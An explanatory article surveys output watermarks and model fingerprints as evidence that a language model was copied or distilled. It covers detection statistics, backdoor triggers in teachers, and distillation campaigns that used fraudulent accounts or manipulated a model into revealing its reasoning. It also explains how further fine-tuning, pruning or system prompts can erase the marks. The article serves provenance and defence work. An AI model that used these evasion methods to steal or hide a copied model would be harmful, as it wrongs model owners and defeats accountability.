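# Output watermarks and model fingerprints as evidence that a language model was copied, and why detection does not prevent theft

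## Two ways to copy a language model, and the evidence each leaves

Output watermarks and model fingerprints are two techniques for showing that someone has copied a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An output watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model generates. A fingerprint is a feature of the model itself that distinguishes it from others, such as a strange answer to a secret question. Both attract interest because copying a finished model costs far less than building one. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

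A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit ℓ a probability proportional to e^ℓ. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then samples one token, which means drawing it at random with those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.5, the most likely of the three tokens would be drawn about 87% of the time.

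The logits depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (usually billions of them) that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights under a licence. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's program sends a prompt and receives text but not the weights.

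### The two routes

Weight copying means taking or reusing a model's weights through a leak, a break-in or a breach of licence. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an old Mistral model. Someone who copies weights usually changes them slightly before using them, commonly through fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) or pruning (deleting the less useful weights).

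In distillation, the copier sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the teacher's answers. This requires neither access to the teacher's weights nor a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes, the operators obtained the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with it, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

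Distillation is also a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own large models. It counts as imitation only when the teacher's owner has not agreed. It can also happen by accident. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions crowd workers who used ChatGPT to write training data that their employers thought was human-written.

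A copy of the weights contains the original's numbers, somewhat altered. A student model need not contain any of those numbers and can have a different size and architecture, so its only connection to the teacher is the text it learned from. A copier can also combine the two routes. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a thief steals a model's weights, distils them into a second model and publishes only the second model's text.

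### How a test of copying works

The tester starts with the null hypothesis, the assumption that the suspect model has no connection to the original. The tester then computes a score that should be high for a copy and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that an unrelated model would score at least as high.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, give an unusually clear version. A provider has marked its text using a secret key and wants to know whether a suspect model has picked up the pattern. The provider generates a set of decoy keys in the same way as the real one, and scores the suspect against all of them. If the suspect is innocent, the real key is just one more random key and could land anywhere in the ranking. With M decoys, the p-value is

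p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1).

A real key that beats 99 decoys gives p = 0.01, and reaching 0.001 takes 999 decoys. A p-value of 0.001 means that an innocent model would produce a result at least this strong about once in a thousand tests, so someone who screens a thousand innocent models at that level should expect to accuse one of them. It does not mean that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be guilty.

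A test's false-positive rate is the share of models it flags among those that are not copies, and its detection rate is the share of real copies it catches. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. Chang and colleagues therefore hold the false-positive rate at 0.1% and compare detection rates among 1,200 students of one teacher. Their method catches 79% of the students in the easiest watermark setting, against 29% for the best earlier method. In the hardest setting, the figures are 45% and 1.3%.

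*WoE Wrote It?* reports detection rates for individual texts of 79.2% and 81.1% for students of two watermarked teachers, against 1.4% and 1.3% for control students. A tester who can collect many texts from one suspect model can detect copying more reliably than these rates suggest.

Some thresholds are also better justified than others. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) plant a fingerprint that appears as a characteristic sentence structure when the model answers maths questions. Unrelated models sometimes produce such structures by chance, in at most an estimated 2.95% of answers, based on control models. A standard inequality then gives a threshold for a test of 100 questions: 100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22. If the control models resemble the suspect models, an unrelated model should give more than 22 such answers in at most one in a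 thousand tests. Many tests have no such derivation. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes most existing methods as relying on empirical thresholds, learned classifiers or simply picking the most similar candidate.

Tiny p-values from two tests can be evidence of different things, because the tests' null hypotheses differ. In the test by Sander and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the suspect never trained on the teacher's outputs. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), it is that two models started from separate random weights, and under that paper's definition a distilled student counts as independent of its teacher. Chang and colleagues apply a negative result only to the subject they tested, so a model that passes on mathematics might still have learned programming from the same teacher.

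The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how much the tester can see. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the answers, as any customer can. White-box access means seeing the weights, or at least the probabilities the model gives to each token. Usage varies somewhat, and *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) counts output probabilities as black-box. White-box tests are generally stronger, but they suit suspects whose weights are public, and a copier who wants to hide the copying can keep the weights private.

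### The kinds of evidence

The provider's software adds an output watermark as the model generates text. At each step, the software uses a secret key to slightly shift the choice of the next token, and anyone who holds the key can later test a text for the accumulated shifts. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. In the usual schemes, the software makes the shift after the model has computed the token probabilities, so a thief who takes only the weights gets a model that doesn't watermark its output. Researchers have also trained models whose weights produce the watermark without added software.

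Planted fingerprints are usually secret pairs of questions and answers. The owner trains the model to give a set reply to a prompt that nobody would send by chance, and later tries the prompt on suspect models. Sun and colleagues describe two well-known designs. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight private questions, and one expected answer is enough to count as a match. Chain & Hash uses ten questions, assigns each an answer from a list of 256 with a cryptographic function, and requires at least two expected answers. A model that picked from that list at random would meet this threshold about once in 1,500 tests. Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues point out that one paper calls such a mechanism a fingerprint and another calls it a backdoor watermark. It is clearest to use "fingerprint" for features of the model and "output watermark" for patterns in its text.

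Some similarities between a model and its copy exist without anyone planting them. Training leaves a model's weights in an arrangement that fine-tuning only partly disturbs. Zhu and colleagues used this to correctly identify all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of public models. They also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model descends from Meta's published Llama 2. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, credit this type of evidence with exposing a Stanford student group that had plagiarised the MiniCPM model.

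Without a planted signal such as a watermark, evidence of distillation has to come from the suspected model's behaviour. This evidence is harder to interpret, because two models can give similar answers after training on similar data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by comparing the suspected model with an earlier version of itself and checking for a shift towards a particular teacher.

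Finally, the provider has its own usage logs. Anthropic attributed the campaigns against Claude using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing also showed that supposedly separate accounts were working together. These logs record the collection of answers, but they do not directly show what model the collector trained on them. Resellers make the logs harder to interpret by mixing a distiller's traffic with that of unrelated customers.

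| Evidence | Can it reveal weight copying? | Can it reveal distillation? | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | Only if the weights themselves produce the mark | Yes, if the student learned from enough marked text | The key and the suspect's answers; token probabilities help |
| Planted question-and-answer fingerprint | Yes, unless later changes erase it | Usually not | The secret questions and the suspect's answers |
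| Unplanted resemblance in the weights | Yes | No | The weights of both models |
| Unplanted resemblance in the answers | Sometimes | Sometimes | The suspect's answers, and usually other models for comparison |
| Provider's usage logs | No | They show the collecting of answers, not the training | The provider's own records |

### Why a planted fingerprint rarely reaches a student

Copying a model's weights also copies any fingerprint planted in them. A student model trained on the original's outputs learns only from answers to the questions the copier asked. The copier does not know the fingerprint's secret question, so the secret answer never enters the training data. An output watermark, however, is present in the text that the student learns from.

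Backdoors are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and in one set of experiments they mostly failed to pass from teacher to student. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored teachers using an ordinary set of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers misbehaved in 10% to 93% of cases and the students in less than 6%, even though the students had trained on the teachers' token probabilities, which carry more information than text. The researchers attribute this to the triggers hardly ever occurring in the instructions.

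Sun and colleagues confirmed that each of five earlier fingerprint designs was detectable in the model that carried it, then trained student models on 1,000 of that model's answers. None of the five was detectable in any student. Their own fingerprint did pass to students, because it appears in answers to ordinary maths questions. When 5% of the training examples were maths questions, the student produced the fingerprint's structure in 57 of 100 answers, above the detection threshold of 22. When there were none, the test did not detect the fingerprint. The important distinction is therefore between marks that appear in ordinary answers and marks that appear only in response to a secret prompt. A few planted fingerprints are of the first kind, as are output watermarks.

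Sander and colleagues tested output watermarks by training a student model on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, of which 5% came from a watermarked teacher. They had access to the student's token probabilities and detected the watermark with a p-value below 0.00001.

One of the five designs that failed in Sun and colleagues' comparison was itself a token-level watermark, trained into the model's answers to maths questions. It did not show up even in students whose training examples were 80% maths. The likely reasons are the small amount of text and the use of an ordinary detector. Sander and colleagues found that ordinary watermark detectors are ineffective on a student's output because the inherited trace is so weak, and they had to design a special procedure to find it. A mark in the training text can reach the student, but a tester still needs enough of that text and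 a sensitive enough test to detect it.

### Noticing, proving and stopping

Discussions of model theft often run together three aims: noticing that copying is going on, proving it to someone else, and stopping it.

A provider that only wants to notice copying may need only its logs. It can tolerate false alarms because it can investigate further before acting. Anthropic detected one of the campaigns against Claude while the campaign was still running, before the laboratory responsible had released the model it was training.

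Proof has to convince people who have no reason to trust the provider and may never see its logs. A false alarm here means a wrongful accusation, so Shao and colleagues list a low false-positive rate among the basic requirements for fingerprints. Watermarks and fingerprints are mainly used to provide this kind of proof. They need a suspect model to test, so in distillation they can be used only after the copier has collected the answers and trained on them.

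To prevent copying, a developer has to act before the copy is trained, by limiting the answers a copier can collect or making them less useful as training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's newer methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. An output watermark doesn't reduce the amount harvested unless the risk of detection deters the copier.

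## The case for output watermarks: a student inherits the teacher's mark

A student model learns its teacher's word choices along with its answers. If a secret key influenced those choices, the student picks up some of that influence, and whoever holds the key can test for it. Researchers developed watermarks to recognise machine-written text, so evidence of distillation is a by-product. The strength of that evidence depends on how the mark gets into the text.

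### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the scheme that much later work builds on. The provider's software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It feeds the preceding token and the secret key into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
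2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples a token as usual.

The new token then determines the next green list, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". The tokens that go into the hash are called the window. The original scheme uses a window of one preceding token, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) extends it to any number of tokens.

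If only the second of the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example is green and δ is 2, its logit rises to 3 and its probability rises from 24% to 71%. If the first token instead had a logit of 10, because it is the only sensible continuation, the same bonus would raise the second token's probability from about 0.01% to 0.09%, and the software would still pick the first token almost every time.

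Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a simpler rule that banned red tokens, but a ban would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack", so they add a bonus to green tokens instead. The drawback is that predictable text carries little of the mark. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, their formula for the minimum expected share of green tokens gives 50% where the model is certain of the next token, the same as in unmarked text, and approaches 88% where a great many tokens are equally likely.

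To check a text, the holder of the key rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. This takes the key and the text but not the model. In an unmarked text of T tokens, the expected count is γT, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). The test score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds the expected one:

z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

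If γ = 0.5 and a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens, the expected count is 100, the standard deviation is about 7.1 and z ≈ 4.2. Roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 would score this high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They generated 200-token passages with a small language model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of the passages exceeded the threshold. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically memorised text that the model was reciting.

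The formula treats tokens as independent, like coin tosses, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains another green token each time the full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. They also suggest longer windows, because longer sequences recur less often. Both points matter more when the tester scores hundreds of thousands of tokens from a suspect model.

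### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, and a large bonus makes the text noticeably worse. Other schemes change only the source of the randomness used to pick tokens. A scheme is distortion-free if, averaged over random keys, each token has exactly the probability the model assigned it.

The Gumbel-max scheme, based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows how this is possible. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics. The key and the window together give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking number R between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

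Suppose the three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% receive R values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Their scores are about 0.35, 0.65 and 0.003, so the second token wins. A different window would give different R values, and over many windows the second token wins 24% of the time, as it would under ordinary sampling. The mark is the tendency of winning tokens to have high R values.

A detector recomputes R for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. Marked text scores more, by an amount that grows with the entropy of the model's choices, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. In the three-token example, the average is at least 1.5. Text with only one possible continuation at each step would carry no mark.

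With a fixed key, Gumbel-max always produces the same answer to the same prompt, and the model can get stuck in a loop. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this by drawing a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and running a tournament between them in pairs. In each round, the key and the window assign every candidate a 0 or a 1, and the candidate with the higher number in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. TextSeal, from Meta, keeps the Gumbel-max rule but switches at random between two keys, using the second for 10% of tokens by default.

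Readers do not seem to notice the TextSeal watermark. Sander and colleagues had people compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages without knowing which answer in each pair was marked. The raters had no preference in 79% of cases. In the rest, they preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times.

### Which models mark their text

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind used a watermarked model for part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

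Text watermarks have spread recently largely because of European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. In July 2026, Anthropic and several other large AI developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code does not require watermarks in free-form text of under 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal. Adoption has also been uneven. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking efforts focused mainly on images and audio.

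According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark is now carried by Claude models launched from August 2, 2026 onwards and by many older ones. The mark applies worldwide, to Anthropic's own apps, the API, and Claude models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so anyone who now collects Claude's answers in bulk is collecting marked text by default. The main exception is six older models, whose output may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings.

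Anthropic says it marks text to comply with the AI Act, not to protect against distillation, and the design reflects this. The mark carries no information about users, so finding it in a student would point to Claude as the teacher but would not identify the account that collected the answers. The mark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where the model has few interchangeable words. This makes it less useful against distillers, because Claude's programming skill is one of the things a competitor would most like to copy.

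### How a student picks up the mark

Training teaches a student to predict the next token of its teacher's text. Suppose the watermark uses a window of two words, and the key makes "grey" green and "overcast" red after "cold and". The teacher then writes "cold and grey" somewhat more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its answers learns to give "grey" a slightly higher probability in that position. The student can learn thousands of these small biases from any marked text, including text posted on the public web, even if its developer doesn't know that a key exists.

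Distortion-free schemes also leave traces. They preserve the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses only one or two, and under any particular key each window has its own favoured tokens.

The preferences are specific to each window, because green lists for different windows are unrelated. Learning that "grey" follows "cold and" does not help the student predict which words are green after "warm and". The student can show the mark only in windows that appeared in its training data.

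The resulting trace is usually too faint to find in a single answer. For example, if γ = 0.25 and 26% of the student's tokens are green, 1,000 tokens contain 260 green ones where chance predicts 250, and z ≈ 0.7. A model without the watermark bias would score at least that high nearly one time in four. In 100,000 tokens, there are 26,000 green ones where chance predicts 25,000, and z ≈ 7.3, for a p-value of about 1 in 7 trillion. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so a hundred times as much text gives ten times the score. A tester who can keep querying the student can therefore get strong evidence from a bias of one percentage point, provided that the tokens are independent.

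A copier can also use a teacher as a grader, training the student on the scores the teacher gives to the student's own answers. The student is never trained on the teacher's text, so an ordinary output watermark cannot pass to it. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to hide a mark in the scores. The mark appears in the student as a tendency to use certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem.

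### The first test for an inherited watermark

Sander and colleagues introduced the test for language models in 2024 and called the effect radioactivity. An ordinary watermark detector does poorly on a student's text because most windows in it played no part in passing on the mark and only add noise. Their method concentrates on windows where the student could have learned the mark.

Testing for the mark is fairly simple if the tester has the suspect's weights. The tester feeds marked text from the teacher into the suspect and looks at which token the suspect predicts at each position. The teacher really produces every window in that text, and many of those windows are likely to have occurred in the student's training data too. If the tester has only an API, the next best option is to send prompts resembling those the copier probably used and score only the tokens whose preceding window also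 occurs in the teacher's marked text.

The teacher in the main experiment was a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the student was the original Llama model of the same size. The watermark used a window of two preceding tokens, a green share of 0.25 and a strong bonus of δ = 3. With access to the student's weights, marking 5% of the training text was enough for a p-value below 0.00001, while through an API it took about 10%. The API test used around 1.5 million tokens of the suspect's output, equivalent to over 10,000 short answers.

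Those figures assume that the provider does not know which of its answers the copier used. Testing is much easier if the provider has kept those answers. When marked text made up only 1% of the training data, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the student's weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ through its API. The records can also include a lot of text the copier never used. In a test with access to the weights and 5% marked training text, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁶ even when only a twentieth of the text on file had gone into the student. If usage logs point to a suspicious group of accounts, the answers sent to those accounts are therefore the best material for the watermark test.

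The prompts in these tests contain marked text, and language models tend to repeat phrases from their prompts. A model that was never trained on marked text can therefore produce green tokens by repeating the prompt, which could lead to a false accusation. To avoid this, Sander and colleagues ignore any window that has already appeared in the prompt or earlier in the text the model is reading. They also count each combination of window and token only once.

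They also tested the procedure without the rule about earlier windows, using models that had not been trained on marked text. The p-values for such models should average 0.5. Without the rule, they averaged less than 10⁻³⁰ in the API test, which would have looked like overwhelming proof of copying. With the rule in place, the average was 0.42. A tiny p-value is reliable only if the scored tokens are independent, and omitting this one rule was enough to violate that assumption.

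Window length made a large difference. In another experiment, the researchers trained students entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens through an API. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, about 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length, so a student sees each long window too rarely to learn which tokens the watermark favours after it. Longer windows make the ordinary text detector more trustworthy, for the reason that Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave, but they make the mark much harder for a student to inherit.

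The subject and language of the test matter for the same reason. For a student trained on marked English text, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ with English prompts, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² with prompts in four other languages.

### Making the mark easier to learn

The green-list scheme gives the same bonus to every green token, including tokens that the model would hardly ever use and from which a student would learn little. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) redesigned it with students in mind. Despite the title, their mark is an output watermark, because it is in the teacher's text rather than in the teacher itself.

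At each step, their method favours the tokens that would do most to make a student prefer green ones. The provider cannot know what the student will be, so the method uses a smaller model, the proxy, in its place. Training the proxy on a token would move its weights in some direction. The method compares this with the direction that most quickly raises the proxy's total probability of choosing a green token. The more closely the two directions align, the more useful the token is for planting the mark.

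Working this out exactly for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow. Xu and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that training affects all logits equally strongly and independently of one another. They prove that this holds exactly when only the last layer of the proxy is trainable. For other models it is an approximation. The calculation then reduces to a formula that needs only the proxy's ordinary predictions. If q is the proxy's probability for a token, and L is its total probability for all green tokens, the adjustment Δ to the token's logit is

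Δ = q × (1 − L) for a green token, and Δ = −q × L for a red one.

The software multiplies Δ by a strength setting λ and adds the result to the teacher's logit.

In the three-token example with only the second token green, L is 0.24 and the adjustments are −0.16, +0.18 and −0.02. The third adjustment is the smallest because that token is unlikely. At λ = 64, the second token's logit rises by about 12 and the first token's falls by about 10, so the green token is almost certain to be chosen. Where the proxy gives one token nearly all the probability, all the adjustments are close to zero. The method therefore changes the logits substantially only where several continuations are plausible.

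To test a suspect, the provider takes n contexts that all end in different windows and measures g, the suspect's average probability of choosing a green token. The p-value is then at most

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The bound is conservative. With γ = 0.5, g = 0.51 and 10,000 contexts, it gives 0.14, while a z-test would give about 0.02. With 100,000 contexts, it gives 2 × 10⁻⁹. But the bound needs few assumptions, and it did not understate the false-positive rate at any threshold among 100 students trained on unmarked text.

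Xu and colleagues compared their mark with the plain green list on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At settings that left the teacher equally accurate, their mark gave a p-value of 0.01 and the green list gave 0.09. They also trained 100 students on each kind of marked text. In the most realistic case, the student came from a different model family than the proxy and the tester saw only sampled text. Thresholds that flagged none of the 100 clean students then caught 55% of the students trained on their mark and 24% of those trained on the green list.

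This is a clear improvement, but it would not support an accusation on its own. A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence if a provider screens many models. Zero false alarms among 100 clean students is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%.

The teacher's loss of accuracy is a bigger obstacle. At λ = 64 the teacher solved around 80% of the problems. It solved 67% at the setting that caught 55% of students, and only 52% at a stronger setting. No provider would accept such losses for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest using the mark only on requests that already look like distillation. But the provider then has to spot the copier first, and any answers the copier collected before that are unmarked. In their experiments, the evidence weakened as the marked share of the training text fell.

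### Strong evidence with the weights, weak evidence without them

Distortion-free watermarks avoid this loss of accuracy in the teacher, and students can still inherit them. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues had a watermarked 14-billion-parameter teacher write solutions to 5,000 maths problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the 2,352 that passed their quality checks. The student's GSM8K score rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student trained on the same teacher's unwatermarked solutions reached 75.5%, so there is no sign that the watermark made the solutions less useful to a copier.

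They then fed the training solutions back through the student and scored its predictions. The p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with more weight on positions where the teacher's choice was less constrained, and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without weighting. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text marks also passed clearly to students. With equal numbers of training solutions, the Gumbel-max mark was the strongest of the three.

The tester had both the student's weights and the exact text it was trained on, which a real investigator would seldom have. Chang and colleagues later used the same teacher, student size and watermark, with a window of three tokens, but looked only at text from the student's API. The 2024 test by Sander and colleagues caught only about 1% of these students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though the students had inherited the watermark.

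### Looking for the mark in gradients

Chang and colleagues looked for a signal that does not depend on the same windows recurring. They began with an experiment in which they could see the weights, training two copies of one model on the same maths problems, one with marked solutions and the other with unmarked ones. Both copies learned maths, and their weights changed in much the same way. Removing the shared change left a difference that they could attribute to the watermark.

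They then moved the marked student's weights in various directions and repeated the test. A small step along the watermark direction made the mark undetectable, but much larger steps along the common maths direction did not. They call the region around the marked student a watermark basin. They reasoned that ordinary further training would rarely push a student out of it, because such training mostly changes how well a model does its tasks.

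A tester with only an API cannot measure the suspect's weights, so their method estimates the direction from text:

1. The tester takes a small, clean model, called the probe. For each of the suspect's answers, the tester calculates the gradient, meaning the change to the probe's weights that would make that answer more likely. Averaging over some 1,900 answers gives a single direction for the suspect.
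2. The tester does the same for text that the teacher generates with the real key, and for text that it generates with each of 999 decoy keys.
3. All these directions look alike at first, because all the answers are about maths and have a similar format. The tester therefore measures 43 unrelated public models, finds the 100 directions in which they vary most, and removes those from every gradient.
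4. The tester measures the angle between what remains of the suspect's direction and what remains of each key's. If the suspect learned from the real key, that key should come closer than nearly all the decoys.

Preparing the keys takes around 450 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. After that, testing each suspect model takes about 1.6 hours. The method needs only examples of text generated with each key, not a formula for the particular watermark.

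The earlier detection rates of 79% and 45% are for windows of one and three preceding tokens, respectively. The table adds a two-token window and two variations that matter in practice. Each cell lists the detection rate for the gradient method, then for the 2024 test, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Window (preceding tokens) | 1,200 students of 24 designs | Teacher marked with SynthID-Text | Teacher's answers sampled at temperature 0.5 |
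|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% / 29% | 100% / 8% | 99% / 2% |
| 2 | 66% / 12% | 98% / 0% | 40% / 1% |
| 3 | 45% / 1.3% | 78% / 4% | 22% / 0% |

Some figures in the last two columns are higher because those columns use a single student design that learns maths well, with 50 or 100 students per cell, while the first column includes many very small models. The SynthID-Text column is encouraging for Google and Anthropic, although the experiment did not test either company's exact settings. The last column shows that a low temperature still weakens the mark, because the teacher sticks to its most likely tokens and the key has less influence over the text.

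Most of the students that escaped detection had learned little maths. Chang and colleagues conclude that a copier could avoid detection this way only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. The gradient method did not always outperform the 2024 test on these weak students. With a window of one token, the 2024 test caught 88% of students based on Google's small Gemma 2 model, and the gradient method caught 7%.

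The method needs a high proportion of marked text. With a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training solutions were marked, and exceeded 90% detection once three quarters were marked. Sander and colleagues succeeded with about 10% through an API in 2024, but they used a stronger watermark that altered the text, and a shorter window. Detection also depends on the intensity of training. Chang and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Detection rose from 16% to 100% as they enlarged that set from its smallest size to half of its largest.

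The tester also has to guess correctly what the student was trained on, and could easily miss the copying by asking the wrong kind of question. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students trained on one maths collection, using a window of one token and a false-positive rate of 1%. They caught all of the students on fresh problems from the same collection and 74% on a second set of competition problems, but only 14% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 5% on programming.

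Ranking against decoys guarantees the stated false-positive rate only on average over randomly chosen keys, and a provider's own key may have a higher rate. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of clean test cases, while the worst of 1,000 keys flagged around 25%. Some of that spread is luck, since even if every key had a true rate of 5%, a sample of this size would probably include one that flagged 10% or more. A provider should still check its own key against many clean models before accusing anyone.

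The most serious weakness is that further fine-tuning on clean text after distillation can make the student's mark much harder to detect. With a window of one token and a false-positive rate of 1%, the gradient method had detected every student of this design. It detected only 1% after extra training on general reasoning text and 16% after extra training on multilingual maths. The 2024 test did better, detecting 15% and 34% respectively. Storing the weights at moderately lower precision hardly affected detection, and neither did deleting a tenth of them or using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

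Many developers would do this kind of further training anyway, without meaning to remove a watermark, and it improved the students' maths scores. The mark was still present in the weights. When Chang and colleagues ran the open-weight test on the original training solutions, they still caught 82% of the students after the reasoning text and 97% after the multilingual maths. Sander and colleagues had found a similar effect on a smaller scale in 2024, when a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened their open-weight result from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A developer that trains its student further and keeps the weights private may therefore leave an outside tester with little evidence of copying.

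## The case for fingerprints: identifying the model itself

The software that runs a model usually adds the output watermark, so copied weights do not carry it, whether they were stolen or downloaded and used in breach of the licence. People who favour fingerprints argue that the owner therefore needs a mark inside the weights, so that every copy includes it. The mark has to survive the changes copiers commonly make. It also has to show in the model's answers, because a copier can keep the weights private and sell access through an API.

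In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu, Fei Wang and colleagues treat identifying a copied model as a separate task from detecting distillation. The simple distance between two models' weights is an unreliable sign of copying, even though measuring it looks easier than planting a mark when the weights are public. They measured the distance from Meta's Llama 2 to 14 other models of the same size and general design. The three unrelated models lay at average distances of 115 to 145. Of the 11 descendants of Llama 2, seven lay within 10, but one called Llemma was at 189, further away than any unrelated model, so no cut-off could separate the two groups. Subtler comparisons of weights work much better.

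### Planted questions and answers

Earlier researchers had planted short triggers such as "cf" in smaller language models. Models that generate text struggled to learn such triggers and easily lost them in fine-tuning. Jiashu Xu and colleagues instead used long, strange keys phrased as instructions. Each key is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer to every key is the Japanese word for hedgehog.

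The owner fine-tunes the model on ten such keys, mixed with 50 ordinary instructions that keep it from producing nonsense. This took less than a minute on one graphics processor for a model with 13 billion parameters. To test a suspect model, the owner enters the keys and checks whether it answers "hedgehog".

Jiashu Xu and colleagues planted the fingerprint in 11 models and reported that fine-tuning did not erase it. In a later comparison, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to three chat models and got much weaker results. After fine-tuning on ordinary datasets, the test succeeded in at most one of five runs on the two smaller models. On the largest, with 8 billion parameters, it succeeded in between zero and five of the five runs, depending on the data and the type of fine-tuning. Deleting half the weights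 removed the fingerprint from all three. The original method was designed for models that continue a text rather than hold a conversation, which may explain part of the difference.

A copier can also disrupt a planted answer without changing the weights by adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before each user's question. When Gloaguen and colleagues told the models to begin by advertising a company's name, the smallest model never gave the fingerprint answer and the middle-sized one gave it in only one run out of five.

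It can also be hard to prove who planted the answer, because anyone who can run a model can search for an odd prompt that always gets the same odd reply and claim to have put it there. Jiashu Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out such claims might require a trusted third party.

### Binding the answers to the questions

Chain & Hash is an attempt to do without the third party. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, take the choice of answers away from the owner and give it to a cryptographic hash function. There is no practical way to work backwards from a desired output of such a function to an input. The owner proceeds as follows:

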